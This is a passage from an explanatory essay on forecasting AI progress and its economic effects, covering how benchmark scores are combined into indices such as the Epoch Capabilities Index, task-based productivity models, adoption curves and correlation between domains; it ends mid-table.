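Fourati also points out that the coherence scores are close to results on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because test designers choose how hard their questions are, and the same models would have scored close to their arithmetic means on an easier test.

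The dispute is about whether an AI system can work around a missing ability. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but this doesn't establish that a machine needs all of them. For example, a system with no lasting memory might keep good notes instead. Reynolds thinks such aids may hide the weakness, and proposes testing whether a system still knows what it learned after a delay and without outside support. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a built-in notebook could improve its memory score.

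### Matching people in every faculty

Burnell and colleagues would record what percentage of the human sample a system beats in each of their ten faculties, without combining these scores into a total. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations.

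This is in effect the minimum rule applied to percentiles. If the median person scored 50 in every domain of the earlier example, system A would pass and system B would fail. Percentiles also give very different faculties a common unit, which raw test scores lack.

Most people would not meet this standard, because they would be below the median in at least one of the ten faculties, which the rule counts as a "significant weakness". If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. Even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be.

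Minimum rules are also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true score is 60 in all ten domains, and each test result is typically off by 5 points. The lowest of the ten results will average about 52, and adding more domains will push it lower. A forecaster who uses a minimum should therefore report the uncertainty in each score, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### Joining tests that different models took

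Average scores give a fair comparison only if every system has taken the same tests, and AI models usually haven't. Developers stop running tests that are too easy for their models, and few people go back to run new tests on old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

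They filled the gaps with a version of an item response model, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The model estimates a capability $C_m$ for each AI model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark. The expected score is

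$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
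| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Models scored on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test, model Y scores 50% on a hard one, and model Z scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, moving from 50% to 80% takes $\ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 = 13.9$ points, so Z is 13.9 points above X. By the same calculation, Y is 13.9 points above Z. Y is therefore about 28 points more capable than X, although they have no test in common.

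With real data, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. To set the scale, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Extrapolating the index

The ECI is useful for forecasting because it can track progress for longer than any single benchmark. It also doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. Extending that line by three years, to October 2028, added 1.65 units, about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

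They also checked what a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. The prediction was slightly too low because reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived that month. On the current scale, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Over a longer period, the error becomes large. Adding 6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives 142 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

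Extending the faster line from Claude Fable 5 gives a score of about 170 for the end of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market, has shown a 73% chance of 170 or more. Its rules allow for an adjustment if Epoch AI changes what the scores mean. Any question about an index needs a rule like this.

Forecasters still have to translate a predicted index value into something people care about. Epoch AI offers curves that convert an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. When it launched the index, it also estimated that a 5-point increase roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete in METR's tests. Both conversions rely on past relationships continuing to hold.

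### What one number leaves out

The ECI assumes that a single capability lies behind every score. This works fairly well, as that capability explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

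The index is compensatory, meaning that good results on some tests offset poor ones on others. It also weights the benchmarks, although nobody chose the weights directly. Steep, reliable benchmarks have more influence because they separate models more clearly, whether or not they are more important. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and abilities that none of the benchmarks test don't affect the index.

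Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues instead that the modelling assumptions set these intervals, as they do for IQ. The essay is right that the scores alone can't show whether the intervals are equal, because a stretched scale with differently shaped curves could fit the scores equally well. Rankings are therefore safer than claims that progress has doubled in speed.

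Even rankings can change when the leaders are close. In July 2026, Epoch AI ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A later Epoch AI table has Fable 5 at 162.5, ahead of Opus 5 at 161.6 and Sol at 161.1. The 90% intervals for all three are about six points wide, so both orders are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

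### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis uses an ordinary weighted average for its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and divides each share among two or three tests. For example, coding's 25% is split between FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%).

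Readers can see these weights and replace them with their own, which is harder with the ECI. They can also see the score for each domain. Raschka notes that Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. For someone choosing a model for a laboratory, the science score is more relevant than the total.

The scaling of a test's scores also affects how much the test counts, though less visibly than its published weight. One of the tests produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Because the test has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that without changing the published weight.

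The index is a compensatory average, but some of the tests in it have strict scoring rules. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% when Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test in September. Each task has about 13 criteria, so if they were independent, a model that met 92% of them would pass only about a third of the tasks. The same answers could have scored about 92% if the test had averaged the criteria instead.

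Changing the tests can change the ranking without any change to the models. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions of the index that appeared within about a week in September 2026:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Version 4.2 dropped a test that had become too easy and added new ones. Version 4.3 switched to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, according to Artificial Analysis. The updates were sensible, but they removed a five-point lead.

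Scores from different versions don't form a trend either. Version 4.0, an earlier revision, lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The older Fable 5.1 had a higher score when it was first rated in September. A forecast of this index therefore has to name the version. The ECI handles new tests better because it estimates their difficulty and recalculates every model's score on the same scale.

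### Choosing the formula

The formula for combining domain scores should depend on what the total is meant to measure. To estimate what share of office work AI could do, a forecaster can use an arithmetic mean weighted by the hours worked in each domain, because hours saved on invoices and hours saved on contracts can be added together. Whether the saved hours increase output depends on bottlenecks in production, which need a separate model.

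A geometric mean suits work that fails if any step fails. Suppose a job has ten steps, one from each domain, and the scores are independent success rates. System A, which scores 0.6 in every domain, finishes the job $0.6^{10} = 0.6\%$ of the time. System B, which scores 0.8 in eight domains and 0.1 in two, finishes it $0.8^8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.17\%$ of the time. An equally weighted geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as these products, because it is the tenth root of the product.

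A minimum rule with a separate threshold for each ability is the best way to decide whether a system can take over a job that needs several abilities. Bookkeeping requires accurate arithmetic but no sense of rhythm, so a single threshold for all ten domains would be wrong.

The ECI is the better choice for comparing models over several years. For example, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are, and found that the median study tested models about 10 points behind the best available. Someone choosing a model for a law firm would learn more from an index built for legal work. Artificial Analysis has one that weights its tests by how often each skill appears in the industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

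A claim that AGI has arrived may depend more on the definition of AGI than on the scores. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one such claim against several families of definitions and found that only a definition based on task performance supported it. A forecaster should therefore publish the formula, the weights and any floor before seeing the results.

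If the combined measure is the lowest domain score, forecasters have to calculate it for each possible outcome and then average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose each of two domains is equally likely to score 40 or 80, independently of the other. Both have an expected score of 60, and so does their arithmetic mean. But the lower score will be 80 only a quarter of the time and 40 otherwise, so its expected value is 50. Taking the minimum of the two expected scores would give 60, which is 10 points too high.

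## Going from task ratings to output, jobs and adoption

The simplest way to turn task ratings into a forecast of output is to add up the money AI would save on each task. Acemoglu (2025) used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.66% in total over ten years.

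### Adding up the savings

The estimate multiplies three factors.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work exposed to AI | 19.9% | The 2023 exposure ratings |
| Share of that work profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in total costs on the automated work | 14.4% | Two experiments with language models |

The first two factors imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years. In the experiments, which covered professional writing and customer support, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the saving in total costs is 14.4%. The result is

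$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 = 0.0066$$

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also gives a lower figure of 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI and the savings on harder tasks will probably be smaller.

Since the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and moderate changes to all three have a large effect.

| Change | Productivity gain over ten years |
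|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 40% of work is exposed | 1.3% |
| Half of exposed work is profitable to automate | 1.4% |
| All exposed work is profitable to automate | 2.9% |
| All three original factors double | 5.3% |

The first factor is the most clearly out of date, because it comes from the 2023 ratings. The newer scores from Dominski and colleagues measure exposure too differently to replace it, but they rise steeply from chatbots to agents, which suggests the true figure is now well above 19.9%. The second factor is weak because computer vision often needs a custom system for each workplace, while a firm can use a general language model for many tasks at once.

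According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of these inputs in 2024 and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, a difference that multiplying each factor by 2.2 would produce. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate. It also cites an estimate by OECD researchers of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

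The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. All of these estimates use much the same arithmetic, so they differ mostly because of their ratings and their assumptions about profitability.

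### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's justification for adding the savings is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of the economy's costs and $a_i$ is productivity at that task, then for small changes

$$\Delta \ln(\text{total productivity}) \approx \sum_i s_i \,\Delta \ln a_i$$

Suppose a company spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The company saves $1, so its total costs fall by 1%. The theorem extends this reasoning to the whole economy, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how bookkeeping fits with other work. In a competitive economy, firms already use each worker and machine where it is worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere would add almost nothing to output.

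The theorem is unreliable when markets work badly. For example, if a monopoly keeps an industry too small, moving workers into it brings a gain that the sum leaves out. The sum also omits new products and faster research, because neither is a saving on an existing task.

For AI, the main problem is that the theorem holds only for small changes. A 14% saving on less than 5% of the economy's work is small enough for it to apply. But if AI did half of all work for almost nothing, the cost shares would change, and the forecaster would need to know how well tasks can replace one another.

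### When tasks need one another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily more of one task's output replaces less of another's. Call it $\sigma$. Below 1, tasks are complements, as when a restaurant with twice as many cooks still needs waiters. If $y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i\, y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

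This constant-elasticity formula is the weighted power mean used earlier for combining test scores, with $p = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean, and as the elasticity approaches zero, total output approaches that of the weakest task.

The next table shows how total output changes when productivity rises in tasks that make up half of all costs and workers are free to move.

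| Productivity in half the economy | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (Hulten's sum) | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | +4.8% | +4.9% | +5.0% |
| Doubles | +37% | +41% | +50% |
| Rises tenfold | +131% | +216% | +450% |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters for a 10% improvement, but for a tenfold improvement Hulten's sum is far too high if tasks are complements and far too low if they are substitutes.

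Now suppose AI makes half of all tasks completely free, so that their output is unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, the free tasks drop out of the harmonic mean. If the workers who used to do them stay idle, output doubles:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1} = 2$$

If those workers move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task has twice as many people and produces twice as much. Output then quadruples:

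$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 4$$

Whether people can change jobs therefore matters as much here as what AI can do. The same formula gives the result for any share of tasks.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Output if workers stay idle | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

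Most of the gain in output comes when the last tasks are automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) therefore argues that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest. Software, for example, is about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer, or 4% if the people and machines that now produce software moved to other work.

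These results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well for AI. When half of all tasks become free and workers move to the other half, output rises to 2.4 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.2, and to 32 times if it is 0.8. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures how easily capital replaces labour. In their model, this differs from the elasticity between tasks because firms can switch a task from people to machines.

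### Steps that must all go right

In some work, a mistake in one step ruins the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The steps' chances of success multiply, so if each of ten steps goes right 95% of the time, all ten go right 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} = 0.60$). Making one step perfect raises the overall success rate to 63%, while improving all ten to 99% raises it to 90%.

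*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a machine takes over five of the ten steps and is right 95% of the time, the same as the worker. The worker now spends twice as long on each of the other five, which halves the error rate on those steps to 2.5%. The chance that all ten steps go right rises from 60% to $0.95^5 \times 0.975^5 = 68\%$. Automation would still help if the machine were slightly worse than the worker, as long as it was right at least about 93% of the time.

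When a job's tasks are complements, automating one changes the value of automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if AI improves smoothly. Partial automation can also raise workers' income, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up task ratings, overstate how many workers AI will displace from such jobs.

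### The order of the steps

Two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can benefit very differently from AI, depending on where those tasks come in the job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps. AI can do several steps in a row, and a person then checks only the final result. In the paper's example, a data scientist lets AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then checks the report.

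Suppose a job has six steps that each take a person an hour. AI can do three of them, with a 90% chance of success at each, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the output. If the output is wrong, the AI starts again. Its running time is negligible.

If the three AI steps are scattered, each needs its own check, which takes an average of $20/0.9 = 22$ minutes including repeats. The job then takes 247 minutes, 31% less than before. If the three steps come one after another, a single check covers them all and takes an average of $20/0.9^3 = 27$ minutes. The job then takes 207 minutes, 42% less than before.

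Firms may therefore give AI a step that a person does better. For example, a step might take a person 25 minutes but an average of 33 minutes to do and check with AI, which succeeds at it only 60% of the time. On its own, the step should stay with the person. But if it falls between two of the steps at which AI succeeds 90% of the time, giving AI all three takes 41 minutes of checking, compared with 69 minutes if a person does the middle one.

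AI can also improve for a while with little effect, then have a sudden effect when it becomes reliable enough for longer chains of steps. For three equally difficult steps, checking only the final result is cheaper than checking every step if AI's success rate at each step exceeds 58%.

The evidence fits the model. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with records of Claude use and found that the steps people give to AI are consecutive more often than they would be by chance. Among similar steps, people are also more likely to give AI those whose neighbouring steps it does. When workflows have the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for fewer of those steps if they are scattered.

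O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the team had a language model generate one, which is an obvious weakness. But they found the same patterns in business processes whose steps practitioners had ordered. Neighbouring steps may also share features that the exposure ratings miss, in which case chaining would explain only part of the patterns.

### How fast the weak links disappear

The table of free tasks also helps explain why economists who accept the same formula can make very different growth forecasts. They expect the last tasks to be automated at different speeds. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Growth from this source averages 2.8% a year if each halving takes 50 years, and 15% if each takes ten.

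Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on the history of automation in the United States. They find that most past growth came from moving tasks from people, whose productivity improves slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

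In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, but the tasks that still need humans slow this process.

These numbers make the historical data look more reliable than they are. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic", and their paper is still a preliminary version.

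According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Davidson and colleagues' (2026) model allows a growth singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit, even with bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation also ends in an explosion. Both models therefore allow explosive growth, but they differ on how likely automation is to spread that fast.

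In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) emphasizes bottlenecks more, which economists consider a serious constraint and many AI researchers do not.

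*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. People keep some tasks that machines could do, because computing power is too expensive to use on them. In the basic version of the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. For example, if the share is proportional to 1 divided by the number of years since automation began, it halves between years 10 and 20, then takes 20 more years to halve again, and then 40. But when firms can reinvest their output in more machines, the model produces explosive growth.

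Physical work could be the longest-lasting bottleneck. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo argues that AI will eventually automate every task that growth depends on. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that physical tasks may need vastly more computing power than mental ones. In Bara's example, computing power grows by 22% a year and the computing needed for physical work never falls. Machines then take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, they would take over physical work after 27 years.

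Gans and Goldfarb's work and the research on task chains examine what happens inside a job or a firm when AI can do only part of the work. Both imply that a forecaster who knows only the average exposure is missing something important, but neither settles how fast growth will be. For growth over several decades, the rating for the hardest tasks matters most.

### From output to jobs

A forecast of jobs needs an estimate of how many more units people will buy, because the number of jobs depends on the hours of work per unit times the number of units sold. If AI halves the hours needed to draft a contract, employment stays the same only if clients order twice as many contracts.

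Suppose labour is 80% of the cost of a contract, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by 40%. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, written $\varepsilon$ here, which says how strongly sales respond to price:

$$\frac{\text{new employment}}{\text{old employment}} = 0.5 \times 0.6^{-\varepsilon}$$

For the same exposure rating, employment falls by 35% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 39% with an elasticity of 2. Employment doesn't change when the elasticity is about 1.4.

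In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans lists six questions that a forecaster should ask about an exposed occupation, including one about demand. Others include which tasks are exposed, whether workers can use the freed time to do their remaining tasks better, and whether firms will change what the job covers. For example, a hospital whose AI reads scans might make its radiologists responsible for monitoring the AI, or hire specialists to do it.

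Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do what is left, so wages can fall while employment rises.

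### From feasible to adopted

Forecasting adoption requires a further factor, the share of feasible work that firms have actually handed over by a given date. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes this with a logistic curve:

$$d(t) = \frac{\bar{d}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_0)}}, \qquad \text{adopted share} = s(t) \times d(t)$$

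Here $s(t)$ is the share of tasks AI can feasibly do, $\bar{d}$ is the ceiling on adoption, $\kappa$ is the speed of adoption, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half its ceiling. Chen uses a long-run feasible share of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, so in the model AI eventually does $0.60 \times 0.80 = 48\%$ of tasks. These values are rough. Chen bases the 60% partly on exposure ratings and presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast.

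The next table keeps the feasible share at 60% throughout and uses invented values for the speed and midpoint.

| Curve | Adopted by 2030 | Adopted by 2036 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 80%, speed 0.5, midpoint 2032 | 13% | 42% | 48% |
| Midpoint two years earlier | 24% | 46% | 48% |
| Speed 1 instead of 0.5 | 6% | 47% | 48% |
| Ceiling 50% instead of 80% | 8% | 26% | 30% |

Moving the midpoint two years earlier almost doubles the forecast for 2030 and hardly changes the long-run forecast. Raising the speed while keeping the midpoint fixed lowers the forecast for 2030, because a steeper curve starts later. A forecaster who expects faster adoption should therefore usually move the midpoint earlier too.

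Adoption reaches its midpoint sooner as costs fall. Its ceiling is lower where the law requires a person to do or approve the work, though a change in the law can raise it again. The cost of connecting AI to a firm's existing systems mainly slows adoption.

Checking and liability may be the hardest obstacles to remove. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. They point out that people could check the output of the first AI products to spread widely, such as chatbots and image generators, in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks are harder to check, and someone has to accept responsibility for mistakes.

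High checking costs don't necessarily keep adoption low. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using AI output that nobody has properly checked. These costs might then reduce the value of AI output more than they reduce how much of it firms use.

Applying a diffusion curve can also count the same obstacle twice. Acemoglu's 23% already accounts for which tasks will be profitable to automate within ten years, so multiplying it by a diffusion curve that includes costs would make the estimate too low.

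### AI progress or its effects

People's forecasts of AI's economic impact might differ because they expect different amounts of AI progress or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the disagreement was mostly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this in a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked economists, AI specialists, accomplished forecasters and members of the public for their overall forecasts, and then for forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

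The economists' median forecast for growth in US output was 2.5% a year, for the late 2020s and for the late 2040s. That is close to the recent rate, although on average they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. Their answers for 2025 to 2029 varied by scenario:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5–2.2% |
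| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2–3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9–4.5% |

To separate the two sources of disagreement, the researchers used a standard result about variance, the square of the standard deviation:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within scenarios} + \text{variance between scenario averages}$$

They then split each part again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the differences between them.

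The published figures allow a rough version of the first split. If the medians in the table are treated as averages, the growth forecasts for the three scenarios have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. When the researchers pooled the economists' full forecasts, the middle 80% of outcomes ran from 0.7% to 4.6%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Comparing the squares of the two, differences between scenarios account for roughly a tenth of the total variance. The rest is variation within scenarios, including ordinary uncertainty about recessions and trade.

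Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Economists who expected modest growth even with transformative AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and often compared AI to electricity and personal computers. The economists' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress was rapid, up from about 3% in 2024.

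The finding is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so if two economists both assume rapid progress by then but disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045, the method counts this as a disagreement about economic effects. Each scenario is also broad enough that people can imagine quite different AI systems. A forecaster could reduce both problems by asking for growth forecasts that assume a specific level of capability in the year being forecast, such as growth in 2045 if AI can do 90% of all tasks by then.

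## Correlation between domains and the spread of the total

A forecaster who expects AI to take hold in about five of eight sectors might put the chance of it taking hold in seven or more at 5% or at 16%, depending only on how strongly the sectors are correlated.

### The variance of a sum

Let $N$ be the number of domains that pass. Its expected value is $\sum p_i$ whatever the correlations, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has an extra term for every pair of domains:

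$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results in domains $i$ and $j$. If every correlation is zero, only the first sum remains, which is the formula for independent domains.

Small correlations matter because there are many pairs of domains. Ten domains make 45 pairs. If each domain has a 50% chance of passing and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number that pass is 2.18, compared with 1.58 if the domains were independent.

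Correlations can also be negative. If a company moved its researchers from images to code, AI might beat expectations in programming and fall short in video editing. The two errors would partly cancel, and the spread of the total would be narrower than if they were independent.

### One hidden factor

The simplest way to make domains move together is to suppose that a single hidden factor affects all of them. It could stand for how well a new training method works, or for how much money companies spend on computing power. Each domain gets a hidden score:

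$$Z_i = \sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\;\varepsilon_i$$

$F$ is the common factor and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck that affects only domain $i$. Both are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two hidden scores is $r$. A domain passes if its hidden score is above a threshold. The forecaster sets this threshold so that the domain's overall chance of passing equals its rating, $p_i$.

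For any given value of $F$ the domains are independent, and the chance that domain $i$ passes is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid F) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + \sqrt{r}\,F}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve below $x$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The factor does the same job as the national shift in the election simulations. With $r = 0.5$, a domain rated 50% has an 84% chance of passing when $F$ is one standard deviation above average, and a 16% chance when it is one below. For a domain rated 80%, the figures are 99% and 58%.

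To get the chance that all ten domains pass, the forecaster multiplies their individual chances at each value of $F$, then averages the products over the bell curve. The table shows the results for ten domains with the same rating.

| Rating of each domain | Model | Expected passes | Standard deviation | All ten pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 5 | 1.58 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
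| 50% | Hidden factor, $r = 0.5$ | 5 | 3.16 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 80% | Independent | 8 | 1.26 | 11% | Over 99.999% |
| 80% | Hidden factor, $r = 0.5$ | 8 | 2.42 | 38% | 99.2% |

In the second row, $p_i$ and $r$ are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to $\Phi(F)$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every count of passes from 0 to 10 then has the same probability, one in eleven, although the expected count is still five.

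The chance that at least one domain passes falls because failures also cluster. If ten independent domains are each rated 50%, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. With a common factor, a low value of $F$ lowers every domain's chance of passing at once, and the chance that all ten fail rises to 1 in 11. The average number of passes is unchanged, so extra passes when $F$ is high must be offset by extra failures when it is low.

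The hidden scores have correlation $r$, but the pass-or-fail results are less closely correlated. For two domains rated 50%, $r = 0.5$ gives the results a correlation of one third. A forecaster who used 0.5 for $\rho_{ij}$ in the variance formula would get a standard deviation of 3.71 instead of 3.16.

Adding domains doesn't solve the problem. If the domains are independent and each is rated 50%, going from ten to a hundred reduces the standard deviation of the share that passes from 16 percentage points to 5. With the hidden factor, it only drops from 32 to 29, because adding domains averages out the variation specific to each one but not the variation they share.

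### Scores, surprises and raters' errors

People use "correlation between AI domains" to mean at least three different things:

- Correlation of scores across models: do models that score well in one domain also score well in another?
- Correlation of surprises over time: when AI progresses faster than expected in one domain, does it also do so in others?
- Correlation of raters' errors: if the ratings are too optimistic about one domain, are they too optimistic about others?

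The spread of a forecast depends on surprises and raters' errors, because these make the result differ from the prediction. Correlations between domain scores are much easier to find, but they also reflect the progress that the forecaster had already predicted.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best AI score in two domains for four years in a row.

| Year | Bookkeeping, forecast | Bookkeeping, result | Warehouse packing, forecast | Warehouse packing, result |
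|---|---|---|---|---|
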